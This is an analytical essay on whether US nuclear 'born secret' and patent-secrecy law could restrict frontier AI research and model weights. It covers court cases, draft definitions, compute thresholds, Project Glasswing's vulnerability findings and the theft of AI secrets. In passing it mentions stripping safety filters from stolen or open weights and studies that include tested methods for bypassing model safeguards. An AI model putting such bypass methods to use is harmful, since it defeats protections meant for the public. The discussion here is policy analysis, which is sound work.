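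Proposals in Congress in autumn 2026 also centred on safety. In September senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for addressing catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026) summarises them as a call for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers.

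Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in September, when he unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban is close to the treaty's aim, but it would bind only one of the two countries that the treaty's authors consider essential.

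## How does "born secret" law work, and could it be applied to AI?

Congress has made one field of knowledge secret by statute, through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and kept the arrangement when it replaced that law in 1954. Lawmakers who wanted to treat AI research the same way would probably start from these acts. They would also face a constitutional question that no appeals court has settled.

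### The Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954

Congress first considered a narrower law. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". According to Arvin Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, legislators found the line between the two too hard to draw. One witness told the Senate committee that basic science and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Early in 1946 Congress also learned of Soviet atomic espionage in the United States and Canada. The act it passed that August covered almost all information about atomic energy. Nearly four decades later, the Corson panel based much of its advice on the distinction Congress had abandoned.

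The act created a legal category called Restricted Data. Under the 1954 version, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* summarises, the category includes all information about:

1. designing, making or using atomic weapons;
2. producing what the act calls special nuclear material, which means plutonium, enriched uranium and a few similar substances;
3. generating energy from that material.

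Under the ordinary classification system, information becomes secret only when an official decides it should be. Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if no official has made a decision about it. Congress gave officials the power to release Restricted Data, but otherwise they only judge whether a particular document fits the definition.

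The government doesn't have to own the information either. A private scientist can lawfully work out something that counts as Restricted Data, but can't share it without authorisation. Quist points out that scientists without a security clearance might not even be allowed to keep their own results.

There is one exception to the rule that information is classified from the moment it is created. Most new ways of separating isotopes, the step that turns natural uranium into bomb material, stay unclassified until research shows a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities.

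Information can stop being Restricted Data in several ways. The Energy Department, which inherited the job from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), may declassify whatever can be published "without undue risk" to the country's defence and security. The 1946 test was stricter and required that publication have no adverse effect. The department and the Pentagon can also agree to move information about the military use of weapons into a separate category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret but open to troops with ordinary military clearances. A similar joint decision can move intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes into the ordinary classification system.

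Reversing a release is harder. Officials long read the Atomic Energy Act as barring them from reclassifying Restricted Data once they had declassified it. After India's nuclear test in 1974, they came to regret some earlier releases, and in 1981 Congress let the Energy Department restrict certain weapons information that was no longer classified. Federal law now also lets officials return some information that had been transferred out of the Restricted Data category.

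Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who discloses restricted data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. If the person only has reason to believe that somebody will use the data for such a purpose, the maximum is ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. Both offences apply to people who hold the data lawfully, so they can cover someone who discovered it independently. The attorney general can also ask a court for an order against anyone who is about to break the law.

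Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, so from 1955 the AEC issued permits that let firms use Restricted Data for civilian purposes. The AEC also created a limited clearance for staff who needed only the less sensitive material. A similar law for AI would need a scheme like this from the first day, or companies could not lawfully let most of their engineers continue working.

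### How the government has treated private nuclear research

For decades, officials mostly got what they wanted by asking. In March 1950, the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, the commission asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and all four complied.

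KMS Fusion, founded by the entrepreneur Keeve Siegel, resisted more. Siegel was paying for work by the physicist Keith Brueckner, who hoped to produce energy by compressing pellets of hydrogen fuel with lasers. According to Scienceline, Brueckner told the government in October 1969 that he thought he had solved the problem, and officials ordered the two men to suspend work immediately. The officials feared the idea was too close to the design of the hydrogen bomb. In July 1970, the AEC's *Classification Bulletin WNP-35* (1970) listed even theoretical calculations of this compression as secret Restricted Data.

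The commission later gave KMS approval to continue, according to an oral history of Brueckner from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Bryan Siebert, a former head of classification at the Energy Department, recalled that officials considered some of the company's technology classified. But KMS is an imperfect example of private discovery because Brueckner had done classified work for the government, and officials suspected he was using what he had learned there.

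The clearest case is SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing it in 1992. In 1996 an American company, USEC, bought the rights to develop it further. In June 2001 the Energy Department announced in the Federal Register (2001) that the secretary had classified "certain elements" of the process as privately generated Restricted Data. The notice is a few paragraphs long and does not identify the elements.

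The department had to publish that notice under a rule it adopted in 1998. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) reported that public interest groups had objected to classifying private work at all. Under the rule, only the secretary or deputy secretary may classify private information, and must do so in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Can information generated by private entities* still includes these terms, although the public notice need not give any details.

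The rule makes "born secret" somewhat less automatic than the name suggests. If a private engineer invented a new enrichment method, it would be Restricted Data immediately under the act's definition, but the regulation seems to make it so only when the secretary signs. No court has resolved this conflict, and the engineer would be unwise to publish in the meantime.

The owners of SILEX did not contest the decision, and it did not end their business. According to Silex, the project continued under American and Australian security rules, and in 2016 the company then developing it signed an agreement to buy more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium from the Energy Department. SILEX may not have been the only such case. The department's head of classification, Andrew Weston-Dawkes, recalled at least one other, also involving lasers, which led Secrecy News to withdraw its statement that SILEX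 was unique.

A company that enriches uranium has good reasons to cooperate with the government. It needs government licences, and in this case the government was also its supplier. An AI company that sells to the public depends on the government for much less, so officials could not count on it to cooperate.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The other law that covers private discoveries is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes how it works. Patent Office staff check each patent application against a list of sensitive subjects and send any that match to the relevant agency, such as the Army or the Energy Department. If the agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office imposes a secrecy order and withholds the patent.

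An applicant who then discloses the invention risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. The order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely, one year at a time. Applicants can appeal to the commerce secretary, although they may not know why the agency chose their invention. They can also claim compensation, a right that a House committee called "more illusory than real" in 1980.

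The current list of subjects is secret. The 1971 version, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) obtained, included chemical weapons but also solar cells and inflatable boats.

Secrecy orders vary in strictness. Some only prevent export and let the applicant discuss the invention with American business partners, according to FAS's *Invention Secrecy*. Another type, for classified technical data, requires the applicant to treat the application like any other classified document (Federal Register, 2025). A general order covers all other cases.

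FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity* reports 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. Most concern inventions by the government or its contractors. Of the 674 new orders the Patent Office imposed from fiscal 2020 to 2024, 76 were on private inventors. In 2024 it imposed 356 orders, nearly three times as many as the year before, none of them on a private inventor. A speaker in *Your patent sucks*, a recorded discussion of these orders, put the 2025 figures at 6,543 in force and 18 new ones on private inventors.

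These orders would not cover most of what an AI company wants to hide, because only a patent application triggers the review. The application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, so a company that would rather keep a training method as a trade secret doesn't apply, and the Patent Office never sees the method.

The act also works poorly against researchers who publish first. American patent law gives inventors a year after publishing to apply for a patent, and a 2011 reform that took effect in 2013 widened the exceptions for earlier disclosures. Nestor argues that this has weakened secrecy orders. If an AI researcher posts a method online in January and applies for a patent in June, a secrecy order in July cannot remove the method from the computers of people who downloaded it.

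### Bomb designs and training methods

The Atomic Energy Act might already apply to what an AI model writes about nuclear weapons, but it does not cover the methods engineers use to build the model, a distinction people often miss.

Kylie Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model giving someone instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the instructions entirely from public sources. They cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976, and say the government classified his work. They reason that models as capable as a physics student could also produce Restricted Data.

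They also distinguish models by how companies release them. If a company keeps its weights to itself, it can filter what users see, so perhaps only a forbidden answer would be Restricted Data. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the filters. If people could reliably extract bomb designs from such a model, some or all of its weights might themselves be "born secret".

Criminal liability is less certain. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody at the company intended harm or had reason to believe the data would be used to harm the United States or help another country. Zhang and Henderson argue that a court might infer this from how dangerous the information is, especially if the company had publicly warned that its models might pose nuclear risks. Using such warnings as evidence would penalise companies for being candid. The argument also stretches the one relevant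 case, in which a judge was deciding whether to stop a magazine article, not whether to imprison anyone.

None of this would make a training method secret. The imaginary method in an earlier section, which halves the computing power needed for a given model, does not concern the design of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material or the use of that material for energy. It would fall outside the definition even if somebody later used it to train a model that could design a bomb, because otherwise the act would also cover the design of the computer used for the training.

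Congress would therefore have to pass a new law. The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, find no other existing power that would suffice. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industrial supplies to national defence, but they think using this supply power to suppress research would invite a lawsuit. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court has also expected clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic or political importance.

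The new law would also have to set the procedure for writing rules. Normally, a significant regulation can spend up to 90 days in White House review before the public sees it, and the agency must then take comments and answer them. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process so that an agency could keep up with the technology. An exemption would also remove one of the few chances for outside researchers to tell the agency that a definition is too broad.

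### Four court cases and what they settled

A law that forbids publishing research is a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech in advance. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

The leading national security case is *New York Times v. United States* (1971). The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, ruling in an unsigned opinion only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the ban. Lawyers usually cite the test in a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, who would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

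Information about weapons might meet that test more easily than a history would. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public documents and interviews, including some with Energy Department employees. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had previously published together.

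Judge Robert Warren, of the federal district court in Wisconsin, granted a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that free speech would be worth little to people killed in a nuclear war. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which specifically authorised the government to seek an injunction. The government had no such statute in the Pentagon Papers case. The magazine appealed, but a newspaper then published essentially the same information, and the government dropped the case.

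The appeals court therefore never ruled. Warren had issued only a preliminary order, and a trial judge's orders do not bind other courts. Quist knows of no other case in which the government has sued an unwilling private party to enforce the Restricted Data rules. "Born secret" has lasted since 1946 largely because almost everyone affected has complied.

Secrecy orders on patents are nearly as untested in court. Nestor thinks they may be unconstitutional when applied to private inventors, but inventors struggle to get that argument before a judge. While an order is in force, they cannot describe the invention, and the government may refuse to reveal its reasons.

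Two disputes over encryption are closer to AI because they concerned software. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export many encryption programs. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint on this code. But the court withdrew that opinion when it decided to rehear the case before more judges, and the government relaxed its rules before they could hear it.

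Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, also wanted to put encryption code online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The decision remains binding in four states, so it is a firmer precedent than *Bernstein*, though it gives code less protection.

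### Are algorithms and weights speech?

Alex Mark, of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply these cases to AI and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Scher helped draft the treaty that would ban some AI research, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

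Engineers write algorithms in readable languages such as Python, discuss them, and teach them to students. Weights consist of up to trillions of numbers that nobody can read as a message. The paper argues that they are instructions to a machine, much like object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit left open whether object code is protected, because the case didn't involve any, though the paper suggests that the court denied it protection. The paper's conclusion about weights therefore rests more on analogy than on precedent.

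One weakness of the analogy is that a digital recording of a song is also a long string of numbers that nobody reads, and the First Amendment plainly protects it. A company that publishes weights could argue that people need them to speak, since they use the model to write. Mark and Scher themselves think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a model. If so, a ban on sharing weights might resemble a ban on printing presses. Scientists could add that they publish weights so others can examine and build on their results.

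The government could answer that the numbers in a song file reproduce something a musician chose to express, whereas no engineer chose the individual numbers in a model. It could also point out that courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. Mark and Scher cite rulings on programs that break copy protection and on files for printing guns. Even if weights are partly speech, a court could well uphold a rule based on dangerous abilities, regardless of the opinions in a model's output.

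The government has a harder case for restricting algorithms, but it could use *Junger* to argue that people download training code mainly to run it. That argument would not apply to a paper that explains the same method in English. A law that restricts papers by subject regulates speech based on its content, and courts normally uphold such laws only if they are narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think an order against publishing AI research would also have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard.

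A new statute would help the government somewhat. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion but stressed in a separate one that Congress had not expressly authorised an order blocking publication. Congress could authorise such orders for AI and include findings about the danger. In 2010 the Supreme Court also upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even training in peaceful methods, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. But that ban covered people working with the groups, not authors publishing to the world.

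The government would still have to prove the harm. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that they saw no demonstration of destruction by AI comparable to the evidence about nuclear weapons. A serious accident would strengthen the government's case, but would not by itself justify suppressing a particular paper. Any disaster that followed the publication of a cheaper training method would be hard to describe as "direct" and "immediate" harm, because somebody would first have to read the paper, obtain the chips, train a model, and misuse it or lose control of it.

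Licensing the release of finished models looks easier to defend. When a licensing system affects speech, courts generally require clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and they require the government to justify each refusal. An agency could test a specific model and give reasons for its decision.

A "born secret" law would be most useful for algorithmic insights, but these are also what the Constitution is most likely to protect.

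### A trial definition of restricted AI data

Any such law would need a definition that researchers could apply to their own work. Here is one attempt, which borrows its structure from the Atomic Energy Act:

*Restricted AI data means all data concerning methods that substantially increase the abilities of general-purpose AI models, or substantially reduce the computing power needed to train them, except data that the responsible agency has declassified.*

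It would cover the imaginary five-page training method. It would also cover a good deal that nobody means to keep secret:

- **General mathematics.** Training a model consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers. A mathematician who found a much faster way to do this for weather forecasting would have created restricted data, perhaps without ever having trained a model.
- **Data cleaning.** If removing duplicate pages from a collection of text allowed a model to learn as much with far less computing, the librarian's technique for finding duplicates would be restricted.
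- **Safety research.** A study of why models make dangerous mistakes in medicine could show developers how to make them better at medicine. Its author would have to keep quiet about the mistakes.
- **Advice to users.** Some ways of wording a request make an existing model noticeably better at hard problems. An office worker who discovered one could break the law by telling a colleague.
- **Published knowledge.** The definition has no starting date, so it would cover textbooks and lecture notes on the transformer until the agency declassified them.

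The last problem was much smaller in 1946. Quist notes that nearly all American atomic information since the start of the Manhattan Project had come from that secret project. Congress was extending secrecy over material the government already held. But much of what an AI law would cover is in published papers and on computers around the world.

These mistakes would count against the law in court, because judges who ask whether a law is narrowly drawn look at how much harmless speech it restricts. Vagueness is a separate problem, because researchers would have to guess what "substantially" covers and could go to prison if they guessed wrong.

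A numerical threshold would be clearer. For example, Congress could restrict only methods that cut the computing needed to train a frontier model by at least half. That would exempt the office worker and probably the librarian, but not the mathematician. But a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one, so researchers could not know whether it met the threshold until somebody tested it at full scale.

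Congress could instead copy the exception for isotope separation and restrict a method once it showed a "reasonable potential" for large savings. Researchers would then have to report promising results, as the AEC told isotope researchers to do in a 1972 notice. Early work would stay open, so many harmless projects would avoid restriction. But by the time a method looked promising enough to restrict, its inventors might already have published it, and readers abroad could run the large test themselves.

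## Can the sensitive part of frontier AI be marked off narrowly?

The trial definition of restricted AI data was far too broad because it covered every method that makes general-purpose models better. The Corson panel judged technologies one at a time. It left a technology open unless it met four conditions: it was developing quickly, it had direct military uses or involved production techniques, it would give the rival a large near-term advantage, and it was not available from a source with weaker security.

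If we replace the Soviet Union with China, these conditions classify six kinds of information about frontier AI as follows. The classifications are interpretations, and those for training methods and test results are close calls.

| Kind of information | Moves quickly into use? | Military use or production technique? | Large near-term gain for China? | No less secure source? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
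| Weights of an unreleased frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some months | Guard |
| Training methods and algorithmic insights | Yes | Yes, as production techniques | Sometimes | Rarely for long | Mostly open |
| General machine-learning theory | Sometimes | No | No | No | Open |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Yes | Attack details only | Attack details only | Varies | Publish scores, withhold working attacks |
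| Safety and interpretability research | Yes | Rarely | No | No | Open |
| Model outputs in biology or cyber | Yes | A few | A few | Only if open-weight models can't match them | Mostly open |

### Model weights and Project Glasswing

Only the weights clearly meet every condition. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a company may need 10,000 or even 100,000 advanced chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. Someone who stole the weights could therefore use the model almost at once.

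The best public evidence that a commercial model can have direct military uses comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations, to search important software for security flaws. It offered them up to $100 million in free use.

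Anthropic reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those by May. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. Few of the checked reports were false alarms, but the model often rated flaws as more serious than reviewers did.

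Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software by 2 November, on a dashboard that covers all its Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of 629 that the maintainers had fixed. Some of the remaining reports will be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an outside check.

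Project Glasswing uses a model's skill at finding flaws for defence, but an intelligence service could use the same skill to break into systems. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks concerned them most. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model was the first to finish both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. While thousands of flaws remained unfixed, a rival with the model's weights could have searched for the same ones.

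The weights meet the condition about other sources only for a time. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The newsletter post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) placed it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on an index that combines many benchmarks. There was no gap on some narrower measures. The Information's *Google Plans New 'Frozen' Chip to Run Its AI Models* mentions that Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard, ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The newsletter post forecast that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview roughly 7 to 12 months after Mythos Preview's April launch. Once anyone can download a comparable model, the case for guarding the older one mostly disappears. That would happen sooner if an allied country had a comparable model and weaker security.

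### Training methods and theory

A training method has no military use of its own, but it counts as a production technique because companies use it to produce models. General theory, such as a proof about why large networks learn, does not. The National Academies panel wanted the Pentagon to drop the science behind dual-use technology from its list of critical technologies if that science was "not process-oriented".

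Whether a method would bring China a large near-term gain depends on how many chips Chinese companies have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A company that learned a new method would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months, while its American rivals kept advancing. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods could make up for a tenfold gap in computing. This is a reason to worry less about stolen methods if the aim is to stay ahead, but a method that makes some dangerous level of ability cheaper to reach still matters if the aim is to keep China from ever reaching it.

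Most methods fail the condition that they be unavailable from other sources. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers released similar models within months. Chinese developers also invent methods, so US controls would often protect something China already had.

There is a better argument for guarding a very short list. Epoch AI describes a study that traced most of the measured gains in training efficiency to two changes. Developers moved from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, and they found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. If a few ideas account for most of the gains, perhaps officials could guard those and ignore the rest.

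The difficulty is recognising them in time. In the same study, the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. It cut the computing needed by a factor of about 6 at 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, although that is far beyond anything the researchers tested. An official who saw only the smallest experiment would have found a useful improvement and no obvious reason to classify it. Researchers had published both ideas before anyone knew how valuable they were.

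A new method could still meet all four conditions for a few months if it brought a very large saving and nobody else had found it. Such cases are probably rare, and the company that discovered the method would be the first to know about it.

### Test results, safety research and outputs

Companies test new models for dangerous abilities, and the results range from a benchmark score to a working attack on a named program. A foreign military learns very little from the score except that a certain ability exists. The panel thought this was often the most important fact about a technology, but the owners of vulnerable software need that warning too.

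The working attack meets the conditions until somebody repairs the flaw. Anthropic already treats the two differently. It publishes totals, but for many unrepaired flaws it posts only a cryptographic hash, a short code that lets others check the details later without revealing them now. Under the software industry's usual rule, the finder discloses a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a repair if that comes sooner. This practice is a narrow, temporary wall that needs no law. Anthropic also redacted some passages of a longer risk report on Mythos Preview, and promised to ask internal and external reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

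Official secrecy can also make these tests worse. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that companies need to know how hostile groups try to acquire and use dangerous abilities, but that the government classifies this knowledge. She wants "more bridges — not higher walls" between companies and the government. She worries most about biology, because the two have no established way to share such information there.

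Research on making models safe or interpreting what happens inside them generally does not meet the conditions about military use and near-term gain. Some of it could make a weapon more reliable, but Americans would also benefit if Chinese developers had better control over their models. The exception is a study that includes a tested method for getting around a model's safeguards, because that is closer to a working attack.

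Model outputs are harder to judge because there are so many of them, and most are harmless. In cyber, an unrepaired flaw in widely used software meets the conditions whether it turns up in a test or in an answer to a customer. In biology, Hersman cites a benchmark on which 2025 models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though it measured knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon. Such answers would give the Chinese state little, since it has plenty of virologists, but an amateur might gain much more. The panel designed its conditions for a rival state, so they understate the danger from small groups. A company can reduce that danger by having its model refuse certain requests.

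Secrecy and refusals at American companies can do little to restrict an answer that a foreign open-weight model would also give. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

### One set of weights, many uses

A narrow wall is hard to build mainly because a frontier model has no separate military part. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose cyber abilities result from its skill at coding and reasoning. The same abilities can help a programmer work on hospital software or a spy break into the hospital.

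Civilian and military uses are easier to separate for uranium than for frontier AI. Most power stations use fuel enriched to about 5% or less, while weapons typically need about 90%, so inspectors can measure how close a civilian plant comes to weapons material. Model weights have no comparable scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block some tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The dividing line is in these safeguards, which somebody who stole the weights could try to remove.

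A wall around the weights therefore also encloses the model's medical, scientific and commercial uses. The effect on those uses depends on what the wall forbids. A company can keep the weights secret and still sell access to the model over the internet, so most customers would notice no difference. Secrecy would hurt those who need the weights themselves, such as a hospital that wants to run the model on its own computers or a university team that wants to study how it works. Classifying the weights would go further, because engineers would need clearances and officials would have to decide whether the model's answers revealed anything secret.

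Supporters of strict protection can fairly reply that weights are unusually easy to mark off and guard. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which is too much for anyone to memorise or give away in conversation. A guard also doesn't need to understand the file's contents or judge which parts are sensitive. An algorithmic insight is harder to protect because people can remember it and explain it to others, and a guard has to understand it to know what to keep secret.

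Controls on a model's weights would still leave gaps. A terabyte of weights fits on a pocket-sized drive. Barnett also warns that once a model exists, its developer may be unable to prove to another country that it has deleted every copy. Controls may also need to cover modified copies, because a compressed version, or one with extra training, may do nearly everything the original does. A rival can also train its own model on the original's answers without obtaining the weights. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, were enough to transfer much of one reasoning model's ability to another. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Even so, Epoch AI expects such copying to narrow the gap between models without closing it, so the weights remain worth guarding.

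### The line in the Smyth Report

The US government faced a similar problem in August 1945. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an account of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The Smyth Report explained fission, chain reactions and the main routes to plutonium and enriched uranium. It left out the bomb's design and most of the chemistry, metallurgy and plant engineering.

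The project's rules for the report let Smyth include, among other things, what competent scientists already knew or could work out, and what a group of about 15 could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

Even then, basic science was not always safe to publish. According to *Security Classification of Information*, American physicists chose in 1940 to withhold a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The measurement was ordinary physics, but it showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water but never had enough for their key experiments. The Smyth Report revealed which methods had worked, which spared other countries some dead ends.

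AI companies already follow something like Smyth's division. They may describe a new model in general terms, but they withhold its weights, training data and detailed recipe. The data may be the closest equivalent to the withheld metallurgy. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the recent progress in training efficiency, and preparing it takes more practical know-how than would fit in a short paper.

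The line protects less in AI, however. A country that learned a secret of atomic bomb-making in 1945 still had to build enormous factories to use it. Chinese AI companies already have data centres, though smaller than those of their American rivals, and could start testing a new training method within days.

Smyth's 15-scientist rule from 1945 may be more useful today than the division between science and engineering. In 2020 Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. Under Smyth's rule, the method would not have been worth withholding. By contrast, no college laboratory could have trained Mythos Preview. Like the panel's conditions, the rule would leave many algorithmic insights open and guard frontier weights. Weights are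 more like plutonium than like physics in that they are expensive to make and can be locked up.

### The 10^26-operation threshold

Even a wall around model weights alone needs a rule for deciding which models are dangerous enough to guard. In January 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), now defunct, added model weights to the export control list. Its test was the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

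A compute threshold is practical because a developer can count operations and knows roughly how many it will use before training starts. More computing also tends to produce a more capable model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites researchers who defend such a threshold as a first filter for choosing models to examine more closely. The threshold is much weaker as the only test of which secrets to guard.

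Better training methods and data erode this line just as they would erode the draft treaty's cap. Epoch AI's best guess is that the operations needed for a given ability fall tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. An ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take 10^24 two years later at the central rate, 2.5 × 10^25 at the low rate and 4 × 10^22 at the high rate, all of which are under the line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a weighted average of 60-fold a year and a median of 16-fold. It measures how quickly developers reach a level others have already reached, which is the relevant rate for keeping a rival from catching up.

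The compute threshold had missed important models from the start. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that rivalled o1 on some benchmarks in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Epoch's more speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25.

Reasoning models expose another weakness of training-compute thresholds, because users can get better answers by letting a model work for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that OpenAI's deep research tool may have outperformed a system trained with 10^26 operations while staying below the threshold. One remedy it considers is a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long computation. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found no existing threshold regime that imposed duties based on the computing a model uses after training.

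Commerce designed its threshold to be adjustable, so officials could have lowered it as methods improved, but it would then have covered more models. Even a fixed threshold covers more models every year as companies buy more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 81 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 will exceed 10^25. Many of them will be unremarkable by then, and putting walls around dozens of ordinary products would be far from what the Corson panel advised. A smaller model with dangerous skills could still fall below the threshold.

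The alternative is to test what a model can do. According to R&D World (2026), an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 does this, using cyber ability measured by a classified benchmark as its trigger. A test of ability tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations, and improvements in training don't weaken it in the same way. But a developer can run the test only once it has a model, and by then the weights already need guarding. If the benchmark is secret, the developer also can't predict whether its model will cross the threshold.

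## How long could AI secrets be kept?

Guarding a model's weights or training methods helps only until a rival gets the same abilities. The rival can steal the secret, hire somebody who knows it, discover it independently, or distil the abilities from the model's answers.

### Theft

The best-documented theft of AI secrets took place at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. Meanwhile, Ding was discussing a senior job at one Chinese start-up and founding another. He told investors he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He moved the files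 to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

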